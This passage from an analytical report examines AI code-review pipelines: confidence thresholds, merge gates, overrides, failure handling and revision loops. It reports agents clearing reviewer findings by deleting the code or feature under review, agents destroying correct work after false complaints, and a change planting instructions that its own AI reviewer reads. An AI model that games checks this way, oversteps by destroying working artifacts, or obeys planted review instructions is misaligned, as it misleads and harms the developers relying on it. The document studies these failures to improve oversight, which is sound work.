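Trębacz and colleagues are concerned with developers' trust. They argue that defences often fail because people find them impractical and stop using them, and that developers will bypass a noisy reviewer. OpenAI therefore accepted slightly lower recall in exchange for findings that developers would take seriously. Choudhary and colleagues write that Uber's engineers start to ignore comments after seeing many false ones. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) also cites feedback from engineers that noisy comments slow adoption. On this view, C includes every real finding that developers overlook because of an earlier false alarm.

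*Refute-or-Promote* describes an extreme case of noise outside code review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, paid outsiders to report security flaws, but permanently closed the scheme after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5 percent. Few teams are choosing between 5 and 80 percent precision. Setting a threshold between, say, 50 and 80 percent depends on how many more findings developers ignore as precision falls, which neither OpenAI nor Uber reports.

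The formula also implies that a single threshold is wrong for most teams, because B varies so much. Suppose a false alarm wastes 15 minutes. If the missing ownership check would create 100 hours of work for the company, its threshold is about 0.25 percent. A complaint about duplicated code may save only 10 minutes, which puts its threshold at 60 percent. This makes Meta's strict filter easier to defend than Airbnb's 70 percent minimum for security findings. Meta's collector looks for maintainability problems, while Airbnb's minimum makes sense only if a false alarm wastes more than twice as much time as catching a vulnerability saves.

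The right threshold also depends on who reads the findings. When OpenAI trains models to write code, it uses a different kind of checker and accepts false alarms in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. No developer has to read that checker's output. Similarly, if an AI author revises the code before anyone looks at it, a false alarm wastes some computing time and perhaps leads to an unnecessary edit. A team could reasonably send uncertain findings to the AI author and apply the strict threshold only to what people see.

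### How losses multiply

A filter can raise precision, but it can't find a defect that every specialist missed. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) describes the same limit for language models that sort the warnings of static analysers, programs that search code for suspicious patterns without running it. The model can only assess bugs that the analyser has flagged. The filters also discarded real bugs, which kept their recall below the 90 percent the company in the study expected.

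To see the combined effect, take specialists that find 80 percent of the defects, a filter that keeps 85 percent of those, and people who act on 70 percent of what remains. Out of 100 defects, the specialists find 80, the filter passes on 68, and people fix about 48:

0.80 × 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.476

These rates are illustrative. Multiplying them doesn't assume the stages are independent, because each rate applies only to the defects that reached that stage. More than half the defects stay in the code even though no stage performs badly. A perfect filter would raise the total to 56.

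The published figures closest to the last rate come from Uber and OpenAI. Uber's developers address about 65 percent of uReview's comments, and OpenAI's developers change code in response to 53 percent of their AI reviewer's comments. Both companies include mistaken comments in the total, so developers may act on a larger share of the correct ones.

The same calculation can test the argument from trust. Suppose a stricter filter keeps only 60 percent of the real findings, but developers trust it enough to act on 90 percent of those. They then fix 43 defects out of 100, compared with 48 under the looser filter. The strict filter leads to more fixes only if the looser filter's extra noise makes developers act on less than about 64 percent of the real findings it keeps. That could well happen, and a team could check by trying each setting for a month.

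Filtering also loses more real findings for some kinds of defect than for others. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested agents that filter security warnings from static analysers. On one benchmark, the best combination cut the false-positive rate from 98.3 to 6.3 percent. It was reliable mainly for injection flaws, where an agent can follow untrusted input through the code to where it does harm. The agents were much more likely to suppress real findings when judging them required knowledge of policy or the specific field. The invoice flaw probably belongs in this group, because the code alone may not show who is allowed to read an invoice.

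### Ranking instead of dropping

A pipeline can also keep doubtful findings and put them at the bottom of the list. Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. They ran the reviewers with GitHub's command-line coding agent, whose standard review prompt encourages models to output only important findings. An alternative prompt asked for comprehensive findings ranked by severity. The table covers the half of the bugs that people discovered only after the code had merged:

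| Model | Bugs in top five, standard | Bugs in top five, comprehensive | Findings per review, standard | Findings per review, comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.2% | 62.4% | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.6% | 52.6% | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.0% | 54.0% | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.8% | 53.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 |

Three of the four models found 5 to 6 percentage points more of the bugs, at about the same cost. The standard prompt had apparently been filtering out findings before any coordinator or validator saw them. Claude Opus 5, which already wrote longer reviews, identified no more bugs in its top five findings than before. Across the models tested, 89 percent of the bugs that a review identified appeared among its first three findings, so a developer who stops after those three still sees most of them.

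The experiment didn't measure precision, and some of the additional findings were presumably false alarms. Ranking reduces the harm they do, but a developer who reaches the eighth finding still has to check it. Anthropic lets users of its local review command make a similar choice. At low and medium effort, the command reports only the highest-confidence findings, and at higher settings it includes less certain ones.

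The second pass can also rewrite the review. Pereira and colleagues had four models criticise and revise their own reviews. All four then detected a larger share of known defects, and a larger share of their comments were useful.

### What the person signing off can see

Suppose the security reviewer gives the missing ownership check a confidence of 75, and the pipeline drops findings below 80. The engineer who approves the invoice page then sees no security findings, just as if the reviewer had examined the page and found it safe.

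The companies' systems mostly hide discarded findings from developers. Wong and colleagues state that Meta's developers see only the findings that pass the validator, not the collector's original list. Cloudflare posts one consolidated comment and has not published how many findings its coordinator drops. When Anthropic's service finds nothing to report, it marks the pull request as having no issues detected and may add a short confirming comment. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, and hidden findings make that mistake easier.

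A technical failure can look much the same. If Anthropic's review crashes or times out, it posts no findings and doesn't block the merge. The check's title reports the error, but an engineer who looks only at the code comments won't see it. *QASecClaw* (2026), which filters security warnings, handles errors more cautiously. If its model fails to respond or returns an unreadable answer, the system keeps the whole batch of warnings, so the failure produces extra false alarms but can't hide a vulnerability.

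A review can give the number of rejected findings, which takes almost no time to read, without listing them all and defeating the purpose of the filter. Anthropic's documentation suggests this approach for minor comments, where the review posts five and mentions how many similar ones it left out. The review could also report that the filter dropped one possible security problem because of low confidence, and link to the finding. A team that stores its rejected findings can also check a random sample to estimate how many were real. It can't do this for findings that a specialist left out because of the specialist's own instructions, since they aren't recorded.

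## Rules for approving, blocking and escalating

Once the filters have removed the doubtful findings, the pipeline has to turn the rest into a decision. At Cloudflare the coordinator makes this decision too. It follows a table that links the remaining findings to a verdict, and the verdict to an action in GitLab:

| Findings that remain | Verdict | Action in GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| None, or only trivial suggestions | Approved | Approve |
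| Only suggestions | Approved with comments | Approve |
| Some warnings, but no risk to production | Approved with comments | Approve |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Minor issues | Withdraw any approval the system gave earlier |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to production safety | Significant concerns | Request changes and block the merge |

If the reviewers' only complaint about the invoice page is that the manual doesn't mention it, that counts as a suggestion, and the coordinator approves the page and includes the suggestion in its comment. The coordinator still approves if the reviewers warn that the page runs a separate database query for every invoice line, provided it finds no risk to production. Cloudflare writes that the table is deliberately biased towards approval, and that a single warning will not block an otherwise clean merge request. If the reviewers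 also warned that the page sets no limit on invoice length and retries failed queries forever, the coordinator might conclude that one long invoice could overload the database, and withdraw its approval. The missing ownership check blocks the merge by itself if it counts as critical.

The table lets "some" warnings pass but may not let "multiple" warnings pass, and it gives no numbers for either, so the coordinator has to decide which word fits. In the first month, the specialists issued almost eight warnings for every critical finding, so most findings above the level of a suggestion fell in the rows where the coordinator has discretion. The severity rating matters just as much, because a change with an ownership flaw passes if the flaw is a lone warning but is blocked if the same flaw is rated critical.

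Withdrawing approval is also weaker than blocking, because it stops a merge only if the project needs the system's approval. Cloudflare does not say how many approvals its projects require or whether one must come from a person.

Findings about the company's engineering standards follow an additional rule. Each standard states its requirements as SHOULD or MUST. A new standard is first "approved" and becomes "enforced" only after a separate decision, which gives teams time to adapt before it can stop their work. Reimann explains that an approved standard produces only recommendations, but when code breaks a MUST requirement in an enforced standard, the reviewer withholds approval or blocks the merge, depending on severity. Reimann describes the roughly 16,000 departures with these outcomes once as blocked merges and once as withheld approvals, so they probably include both. In a post about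 its recovery from the 2025 outages, Cloudflare describes a third consequence, additional manual review of flagged departures.

### The override

A human reviewer can overrule the table by commenting "break glass" on the merge request. The system then approves the change regardless of what the AI reviewers found. Cloudflare built this override for urgent fixes, and it also gets changes through when the review system has a bug or a model provider is down. The system looks for the comment before it starts a review and records each use. Engineers used the override 288 times in the first month, on 0.6 percent of merge requests. Cloudflare is proudest of this figure.

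The 0.6 percent is a share of all merge requests, the great majority of which never needed an override. The share of blocked merge requests that were overridden would be more informative, but Cloudflare doesn't publish it. Its specialists reported 7,425 critical findings. If each was on a different merge request, the 288 overrides would amount to about 4 percent of the merge requests with a critical finding. The true share is probably higher, because some merge requests must have had several critical findings, and repeat reviews list unfixed ones again.

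Even the better figure would not show how many blocks were wrong, because an engineer whose change is wrongly blocked may find it quicker to make an unnecessary edit than to ask a colleague for an override. Engineers can also reply "won't fix" to a finding, and the system then treats it as resolved. Cloudflare does not say whether this works for critical findings.

### How many reviewers a change gets

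Before the review starts, the system decides how much reviewing the change needs. Cloudflare has published a simplified version of the function that does this. It counts the changed files, adds up the added and removed lines, and applies these rules in order, stopping at the first one that fits:

1. If the change touches more than 50 files, or any file whose path looks security-related (for example, one in a folder called auth or crypto), it gets a full review.
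2. If it has at most 10 changed lines and at most 20 files, it gets a trivial review.
3. If it has at most 100 changed lines and at most 20 files, it gets a lite review.
4. Any other change gets a full review.

In a trivial review, one general reviewer reads the change, and the coordinator runs on a cheaper model than usual. A lite review has a coordinator, the code quality and documentation reviewers, and a fourth agent that Cloudflare doesn't name. A full review runs all the specialists and is the only tier for which Cloudflare lists the security reviewer. The invoice page, with 180 lines in six files, gets a full review under rule 4.

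The function sums added and removed lines, so an edited line counts twice and a trivial change can contain at most five edited lines. The limit of 50 files has no effect, because any change with more than 20 files fails rules 2 and 3 and gets a full review under rule 4.

Suppose that after the invoice page has launched, an engineer rewrites the four lines that check who owns an invoice and mistakenly lets any logged-in customer through. The diff removes four lines and adds four, all in invoices/download.ts. Nothing in that path looks related to security, so rule 1 doesn't apply, and the change gets a trivial review under rule 2. If the same lines had been in auth/download.ts, every specialist would have been available to review them.

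By contrast, an engineer might rename the function getInv to getInvoice. The name appears in 60 places across 30 files, so the diff has 120 changed lines. The rename gets a full review, even though the program behaves exactly as before and the compiler will probably report any place the engineer missed. It would still get one if the name appeared only once in each of 21 files, for 42 changed lines.

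### What size and file path miss

A change's line count and file path don't show what the code does. Large changes deserve extra effort because they are harder to review, but small ones aren't necessarily safe. In the Airbnb test, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri observed that permission flaws often enter a codebase through small edits.

Cloudflare's own outages also involved small pieces of code. The .unwrap() call behind the November 2025 crash fits on one line, as does the mistake behind the December outage, which Cloudflare describes in its post on the recovery as a lookup on an object that didn't exist. The company has not published the size of the changes that introduced them. It says in the same post that AI reviewers apply the resulting rules to the entire codebase without exception. A one-line change in a file with an ordinary name gets no compliance specialist, so it is unclear how the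 rules are applied there. The general reviewer may have them in its instructions.

The published function also checks only a file's new path, so a change that moves a permission check from auth/ to shared/ and edits two lines can qualify as trivial. CodeRabbit lets teams set special approval rules for particular paths, and it checks both the old and new paths of a renamed file against those rules.

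A trivial review costs Cloudflare $0.20 on average, a lite review $0.67 and a full review $1.68. Replacing all 52,087 trivial and lite reviews with full ones would have cost at most about $64,000 more in the month, and probably less, since small changes are cheaper to read. For a trivial change, the difference is $1.48. If a permission flaw costs the company $10,000, full reviews pay for themselves if they catch one additional flaw in about 6,800 trivial changes. That calculation ignores the extra false alarms that more reviewers would raise. Avoiding those may be the better reason for having tiers than saving money.

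Meta assesses risk in more detail. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that decides which changes can merge without human review. Most changes written by AI agents have to pass three tests:

- Fixed rules exclude certain code, such as open-source code, and accept changes only from automated sources that Meta has vetted.
- A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. By default the change must be among the safest 20 percent, or the safest 50 percent if it comes from an automated task with a good record.
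- A language model reads the code and looks for signs of safety, such as the removal of unused code, and signs of risk, such as a logic error or a way around a login. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe, and a single sign of risk sends the change to a person.

Adams and colleagues added the language model because fixed checks cannot determine what a change does. They write that the model can clear large but trivial edits that other checks would flag. The renamed function is an edit of this kind, but the model would probably send the permission check to a person.

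RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them when the paper appeared. Engineers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and the incident rate was one-fiftieth as high. These lower rates suggest that RADAR's selection of changes works, but they are weak evidence for the quality of its review, because the changes it selects were already unlikely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random.

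A risk score still misses many harmful changes. Adams and colleagues explain theirs with an example in which flagging the riskiest 10 percent of changes catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. The other 40 percent would be among the changes the score rated safer. One part of Meta has also relaxed its threshold so far that the score hardly affects changes by bots, which leaves most of the decision to the language model.

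### The arithmetic of combining verdicts

A pipeline with several reviewers needs a rule for disagreements. The most cautious rule lets any reviewer block a change. Suppose seven reviewers each wrongly block 5 percent of good changes, and their errors are independent. A good change passes only if all seven accept it, and the probability of that is

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

so the pipeline stops about 30 percent of good changes. If the reviewers always made their mistakes on the same changes, the figure would be 5 percent, and if they never did, it would be 35 percent. To keep it at 5 percent with independent errors, each reviewer could wrongly block only about 0.7 percent.

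The effect on engineers is worse than the 30 percent suggests, because most changes are good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain a serious security flaw, and each of the seven reviewers wrongly blocks 5 percent of good changes. The security reviewer catches 60 percent of the flaws. The other six don't look for them, but each still blocks 5 percent of the flawed changes for mistaken reasons. The pipeline then blocks about 35 of the flawed changes and 287 of the 950 good ones, so nearly nine out of ten blocks are wrong.

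Requiring two reviewers to agree before blocking a change cuts the number of good changes blocked from 287 to about 42, but it also cuts the number of flawed changes blocked from 35 to about 9. Only one reviewer looks for security flaws, so a second vote against a flawed change comes by chance from a reviewer checking for something else.

Agreement works much better among reviewers that look for the same problems. This table assumes three security reviewers, each of which catches 60 percent of flawed changes and wrongly blocks 5 percent of good ones, again with independent errors:

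| Rule for blocking | Flawed changes stopped | Good changes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 60% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 94% | 14% |
| At least two of three | 65% | 0.7% |
| All three | 22% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of three reviewers to vote to block a change works better than a single reviewer on both measures, while requiring a unanimous vote to block lets through more than three-quarters of the flawed changes. The advantage of the two-vote rule shrinks if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Three copies of one model that always agreed would perform exactly like one copy under any voting rule.

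At Cloudflare, one critical finding from one specialist is enough to block a change, but the coordinator can first check the finding against the code and reject it. If it rejected 80 percent of the wrong blocks in the example with seven reviewers, each specialist's error rate would fall from 5 to 1 percent, and the pipeline would stop about 7 percent of good changes. Cloudflare's actual blocking rate seems low. Its table of findings contains one critical finding for every 18 reviews, so at most about 6 percent of reviews had one, counting both correct and incorrect findings.

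The harm from a wrong block also depends on what happens next. In RADAR, any test can block a change, but a block only sends the change to a human reviewer, who would have read it anyway without RADAR. The system approves about 60 percent of eligible changes and sends the rest to reviewers. A team can tolerate many more wrong blocks of this kind than ones that make an engineer repair working code.

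### Who can approve

Companies disagree about how much of the final decision to give an AI reviewer:

| System | Can its approval count towards a merge? | Can it stop a merge? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Code Review | No | Only if the team builds its own gate |
| GitHub's Copilot | Yes, if administrators allow it | Not by requesting changes; it comments or approves |
| CodeRabbit | Yes, if the team turns this on | Yes, with the same setting |
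| Cloudflare | It approves in GitLab, but the company doesn't say whether this is sufficient | Yes |
| Meta's RADAR | Yes, and it can merge the change as well | It sends the change to a person |

Anthropic designed its reviewer not to approve or block changes, so that a team's existing procedure stays intact. The service publishes a machine-readable count of findings at each severity, and a team can write a script that blocks the merge if any findings are rated important. In its training material, Anthropic assumes that the repository's rules will still require approval from a code owner, a person responsible for the code being changed.

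Until September 2026, GitHub Copilot's reviews could not count as approvals. Now every review includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready, which has no effect by itself. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* explains that administrators can also let Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the required number. The feature is in public preview and is off by default. A company can forbid it everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations and repositories, and a repository can restrict it to certain file paths. If the author pushes new commits, Copilot's approval lapses, as a colleague's would.

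A team could use this to let Copilot approve documentation while people approve everything else. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes rules that require a set number of approvals from a named team for files that match a pattern, so a company could require two members of its security team to approve any change in auth/. Because these rules depend on paths, they would miss the permission check in invoices/download.ts, as Cloudflare's tiers do.

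If an engineer asks Copilot to write a pull request, that engineer's approval doesn't count, and GitHub says someone else must approve it. Since August 2026, Copilot's reviewer has been able to give full reviews to pull requests from Copilot's own coding agent (GitHub, 2026). GitHub doesn't say in its documentation whether the reviewer's approval can count on those pull requests. If it can, a repository that requires one approval could merge a change that Copilot both wrote and approved, with no person involved except the engineer who requested it.

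A change can also influence its own reviewer. GitHub says Copilot reads a repository's review instructions from the branch under review so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. An author, human or AI, could therefore add an instruction to accept a certain practice, and Copilot would read it when reviewing that same change. This did little harm while Copilot could only comment. Greptile, which also sells AI review, takes its approval policy from the branch the change will merge into, so a pull request cannot loosen the policy that applies to it.

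CodeRabbit's approvals, also off by default, are stricter than Cloudflare's. Any finding that calls for action prevents approval, unless the team changes the threshold so that only major or critical findings do. A team can also set a maximum risk level, above which CodeRabbit withholds approval and leaves the change to people.

### When a reviewer doesn't finish

AI reviewers crash, time out and reach spending limits. A gate fails open if it then lets the change through, and fails closed if it holds the change back. Cloudflare's engineers chose between the two case by case for the products that handle customer traffic. The company has described in detail how it tries to prevent failures in its AI review system, but has not published what verdict the system gives when one happens.

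The system stops any specialist that produces no output for 60 seconds, and after 25 minutes it stops any that are still running. If a provider is overloaded, the system switches to an older model of the same family, for example from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.5, and gives up if that one fails too. It does not switch models when a change is too long for the reviewer to read, because the replacement would have the same limit.

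The first row of the approval table requires all the reviewers to be satisfied. If the security reviewer timed out on the invoice page and the other six found no problems, the coordinator could reasonably decide that this condition isn't met, or it could treat the missing report as an empty one and approve. Even if each of the seven specialists failed to finish only 0.5 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 3.4 percent of full reviews would lack at least one report, or roughly 2,700 reviews in Cloudflare's first month.

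Anthropic's service fails open, meaning that a failed review doesn't block a merge. Its check on GitHub, an automated result attached to the pull request, always ends as "neutral", even after a crash. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* lists neutral among the results that count as successful, so even if a team makes the check required, a review that timed out satisfies it. The service doesn't retry a failed review by itself, and GitHub's button for re-running a check doesn't restart it.

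Teams that write their own gate can run into similar problems. Anthropic doesn't document what its severity counts contain after a crash, and a script that reads a missing count as zero would let the change merge. GitHub also skips a job if one it depends on has failed, and a skipped job may not block the merge. A crash in the AI review can therefore disable a gate that runs as a separate job and depends on the review job. GitHub has a setting that makes the gate run regardless of how the review job ended. The gate should then require proof that the review finished, as well as a count of zero.

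CodeRabbit's *Request changes workflow* states that the tool's approval stays pending if the latest review is missing, has failed or was stopped by a usage limit. But since October 2026, CodeRabbit (2026) has shown skipped and rate-limited reviews on GitHub as skipped or neutral checks, which count as successful. A rate-limited review can therefore hold up a team that requires CodeRabbit's approval, but go unnoticed if the team requires only its check.

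Copilot uses GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, to explore the whole repository during a review. According to GitHub, if Actions is down, Copilot still writes a review but can't explore the whole repository. GitHub doesn't say in its documentation whether Copilot can approve a pull request based on such a review.

GitLab's approval policies can require human approval depending on the results of security scans. By default they fail closed, so GitLab also requires approval if it can't evaluate a rule or if any specified scanner hasn't delivered a report. RADAR probably fails closed too, because a change needs a positive confidence score to merge and a crashed reviewer can't supply one, but Adams and colleagues discuss only changes that fail a test.

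If a gate fails closed, an outage at the model provider blocks every merge, including fixes for whatever else has broken, unless people can approve changes themselves. Such a gate needs an override, and anyone who can use it effectively has the power to approve. At Cloudflare, that is a human reviewer. CodeRabbit by default lets pull request authors order the approval of their own changes, even if the latest commit has no completed review. The exception is when the team has set a risk limit and the change exceeds it or CodeRabbit hasn't yet assessed the change's risk. Since October 2026, teams have been able to take this power away from authors.

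## What happens when code is revised until it passes

When a merge gate blocks a change, the author revises it and submits it again. If the author is an AI agent, this can happen several times before anyone reads the code. The basic loop has four steps:

1. The reviewers read the current version and report their findings.
2. If the merge gate accepts the change, the loop stops and the change goes to a person for sign-off.
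3. If the change has used up its allowed rounds, or a rule calls for human judgement, the loop stops and a person takes over.
4. Otherwise the author revises the change, and the loop returns to step 1.

### Cloudflare's rules for repeat reviews

In the first month, Cloudflare's system reviewed each merge request an average of 2.7 times. That includes 1.7 repeat reviews, which run when the author pushes new commits. Some of these repeats were probably unrelated to the AI's findings, since an engineer may also push a commit because a test failed or a colleague asked for a change. Cloudflare doesn't mention a limit on the number of rounds.

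In a repeat review, the coordinator receives the full text of its last comment, the comments it attached to particular lines, and the status of each. It then follows these rules:

| What has happened to an earlier finding | What the coordinator does |
|---|---|
| The author fixed it | Leaves it out, and the system closes the discussion |
| The author has not fixed it | Reports it again, even if nothing has changed |
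| A person marked it as resolved | Accepts this unless the problem has become materially worse |
| A developer replied "won't fix" or "acknowledged" | Treats it as resolved |
| A developer replied "I disagree" | Reads the reasons, then closes the discussion or argues back |

Suppose the security reviewer reports that the invoice page never checks who owns an invoice, and the engineer adds a check that the visitor is logged in. Any customer can still read any invoice, so the coordinator has to recognise that the new check doesn't solve the problem and report the problem again.

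In Cloudflare's system, an engineer who disputes a finding has to persuade the coordinator, but one who replies "won't fix" can close it without giving a reason. That makes sense for a developer who will be accountable for the decision. Cloudflare doesn't say whether its coding agents can post the same reply. If they can, they could close any finding without justifying it.

### Repeated chances to miss a defect

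Suppose the ownership flaw stays in the code through three rounds. The reviewers miss it 30 percent of the time in each round, independently, and nothing else is wrong with the change. The loop ends as soon as the reviewers miss the flaw once, and the probability of at least one miss in three rounds is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

The reviewers are as good as they were in the first round, but the author has had three attempts to get past them.

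This calculation applies when the author fails to repair the flaw, the reviewers examine the code afresh each round, and the loop accepts the code the first time it passes. If the author repairs every reported defect, extra rounds help. For example, if other findings keep the loop going for three rounds, the flaw survives only if the reviewers miss it in all three, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7 percent.

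Most authors will fall somewhere between. Suppose the author repairs the flaw in half the rounds in which the reviewers report it. The probability that they report it and it still remains is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the probability that it passes within three rounds is

0.3 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35²) ≈ 0.44

Remembering earlier findings reduces the risk. Under Cloudflare's rules, once the coordinator has posted a finding, it must keep reporting it until the author fixes it or someone closes it, so a specialist's later miss no longer matters. The coordinator can still mistake a bad fix for a good one. If it does so 5 percent of the time, and the author never repairs the flaw, the probability of a pass within three rounds falls from 66 percent to

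0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.37

Most of the remaining risk comes from the first round, because the coordinator has no record of unreported defects. Its record also seems to exclude findings the coordinator dropped as doubtful, since Cloudflare mentions only posted comments.

Repeated reviews by the same model tend to miss the same errors. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, planted five errors in each of 30 items (ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. In one test, a first review found an average of 2.67 errors per item, and a second, fresh review added only 0.43. If the misses had been independent, the second review would have added about 1.2. The two reviews were equivalent, so the second presumably also missed about 0.43 errors per item that the first had caught, or 16 percent of the first review's catches.

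A reviewer that has caught a defect once will therefore probably catch it again, so the risk in the first example is between 30 and 66 percent. For the same reason, extra rounds are less likely to catch a defect that the first round missed.

### Satisfying the reviewer

An agent can clear the ownership finding by deleting the invoice page. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) measured how often agents clear findings by deleting code. The experiment used 25 pull requests with 31 planted defects, most of which broke a project's own rules, such as which part of a program may use which. Three models in the coding tool Claude Code tried to repair each pull request five times. In one set-up, they reviewed the change without help. In another, they received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker, and could make a second pass if any findings remained. The checker could also warn an agent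 that it had deleted a file belonging to the new feature.

A run counts as repaired in this table if the defects are gone, the code compiles and the feature is still there. The last three columns count the runs, out of 125, in which the agent got rid of the defects but also removed a file that the pull request had added, or its contents:

| Model | Repaired without findings | Repaired with findings and deletion warning | Removed without findings | Removed with findings, no deletion warning | Removed with both |
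|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Good findings clearly helped, but without the deletion warning, 14 to 23 percent of the runs still ended with the defects gone and a file missing or empty. A gate that checks only for remaining findings would have accepted those changes.

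The deletion warning did not cover every shortcut. In two Python pull requests, a validator (code that checks input) relied on a forbidden import. Agents often deleted the validator, which removed the behaviour the pull request was supposed to add. They kept its file, so the warning did not apply.

Wynter's company makes the checker, which detected all 31 planted defects. Few reviewers would catch them all. When agents instead received comments from GitHub's Copilot reviewer, Haiku repaired 32 percent of the defects and Sonnet 46 percent, not significantly different from their results without findings. That comparison favours the checker, because Copilot had no custom instructions with the projects' rules and the agents got only one pass.

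An incomplete finding can make an agent do worse than it would alone. One pull request added a required parameter to a shared function but left four existing calls without it. Working alone, Haiku fixed the problem in all five runs. When it worked from the checker's findings, which listed only one of the four calls, Haiku fixed that call and stopped in four of five runs. The checker then reported no more problems, so the loop ended with three calls still broken.

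Revision can end with code that passes review but doesn't meet the requirement, even if the model learns nothing between rounds. The model keeps revising until a version passes, so any edit that clears the reviewers' findings ends the loop.

The same pattern appears with static analysers. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared a loop that feeds an analyser's warnings back to a model with a method that generates several independent versions and keeps the highest-ranked. With the same number of model calls, the feedback loop did better only on the analyser's own count of problems. A separate AI judge rated the loop's code lower for every model tested.

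### Acting on false alarms

When doubtful findings go to the AI agent that wrote the code, no developer has to read them. How much harm the wrong ones do depends on how the agent responds to them.

A coding agent that revises its code until it passes review will receive many false alarms. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3 percent of CodeRabbit's reviews. False alarms were the reason for 43.3 percent of those rejections, which is about a quarter of all the reviews.

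Letting a reviewer run code doesn't necessarily help. In an experiment from *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, a coding agent that could run code accepted none of 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. In nearly all the sessions where it ran anything, it first replaced the program with its own fix and tested only the fix.

Agents also edit correct code when asked to look for problems. Wynter included five pull requests with no defects. When told to review these and fix any problems, Haiku made unnecessary edits in 64 percent of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Fable did so in 80 percent and removed the feature in the other 20 percent. When given Copilot's comments, Haiku and Sonnet each edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. When the checker reported nothing, all three left the code alone, but in that case they had been told to fix only what it reported.

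*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when someone wrongly blames an agent's finished work. In each of its 365 tasks, the work was correct before the accusation arrived. The agent could see the reasons for the existing state, but the facts that would disprove the accusation were in outside systems it couldn't reach, and the accusation didn't name a remedy. A careful agent would keep the work and ask for evidence. After the agent responded, the researchers replayed a fixed set of events to see whether it had broken anything.

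In one task, an infrastructure manager blames an approved security certificate for a mismatch and asks the agent to fix the problem. The replay makes 60 secure connections to the site, and all of them fail if the agent removes the certificate. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted the certificate after noting that no replacement existed and that the service needed it.

Across 14 models running in Claude Code, the share of runs in which agents damaged correct work ranged from 12.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1 percent for MiniMax M2.7. It was 19.7 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even in runs where Sonnet 5 had made full use of the evidence supporting the existing work, it damaged that work 8 percent of the time.

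Mao and colleagues then tried several safeguards on two of the models. One was a written rule that the agent must present new evidence, which others can check, before it deletes or reverses verified work. This reduced the share of damaged runs from 41.9 to 13.2 percent. Another blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed them, which lowered the share to 11.9 percent.

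Unlike these accusations, ordinary review findings usually point to a place in the code that the agent can inspect. The accusations were also all false, so an agent that ignored every one would cause no damage.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) comes closer to code review and includes valid complaints as well as mistaken ones. Bui, who works at Google, tested only Gemini models. In interactive coding sessions, the models edited files after 56 to 80 percent of mistaken complaints that gave no failing case, though many of those edits did no harm. In another experiment, a reviewer challenged one requirement of a finished patch, and hidden tests determined whether the complaint was valid. When the complaint was mistaken, the four models in this experiment broke the requirement in 9 to 21 percent of cases.

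These last figures allow a rough estimate of the harm done by sending an AI author a false alarm. Suppose breaking a working requirement is as bad as leaving a defect in place, and the agent repairs every real defect reported to it. If a false alarm leads the agent to break a working requirement 9 to 21 percent of the time, its expected harm C is 0.09 to 0.21 times the benefit B of catching a defect. The earlier formula, C / (B + C), then gives a threshold of about 8 to 17 percent. A team can still send an AI author findings that are more likely wrong than right, but it should hold back those whose chance of being right is below the threshold.

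Bui proposes that the agent write down its main claims about the work, and its confidence in each, before it reads the complaint. If the complaint is vague and the agent was confident, the agent keeps the work and asks which case failed. In the experiment with hidden tests, a version of this record reduced the damage to between 0 and 9 percent.

A record protects correct drafts better when it is written before a complaint than after. In a study of 20 reports and calculations, agents spoiled correct drafts in 55 percent of trials without a record, 45 percent with a record written after the complaint, and 12 percent with one written before it. Agents with the earlier record still fixed 23 of 25 flawed drafts, compared with 24 without it. Telling an agent to stand firm works less well. One model given such instructions left the code unchanged after more than half of the valid bug reports.

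### Quality over many revisions

Code can also get worse even when no single revision looks bad. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 15 agents 36 programming problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent had to extend its own earlier code to meet new requirements, without seeing the hidden tests or any quality scores.

The researchers measured structural erosion, the extent to which a program's complexity is concentrated in a few functions that are already complicated. They used cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function, and gave each function a weight:

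weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

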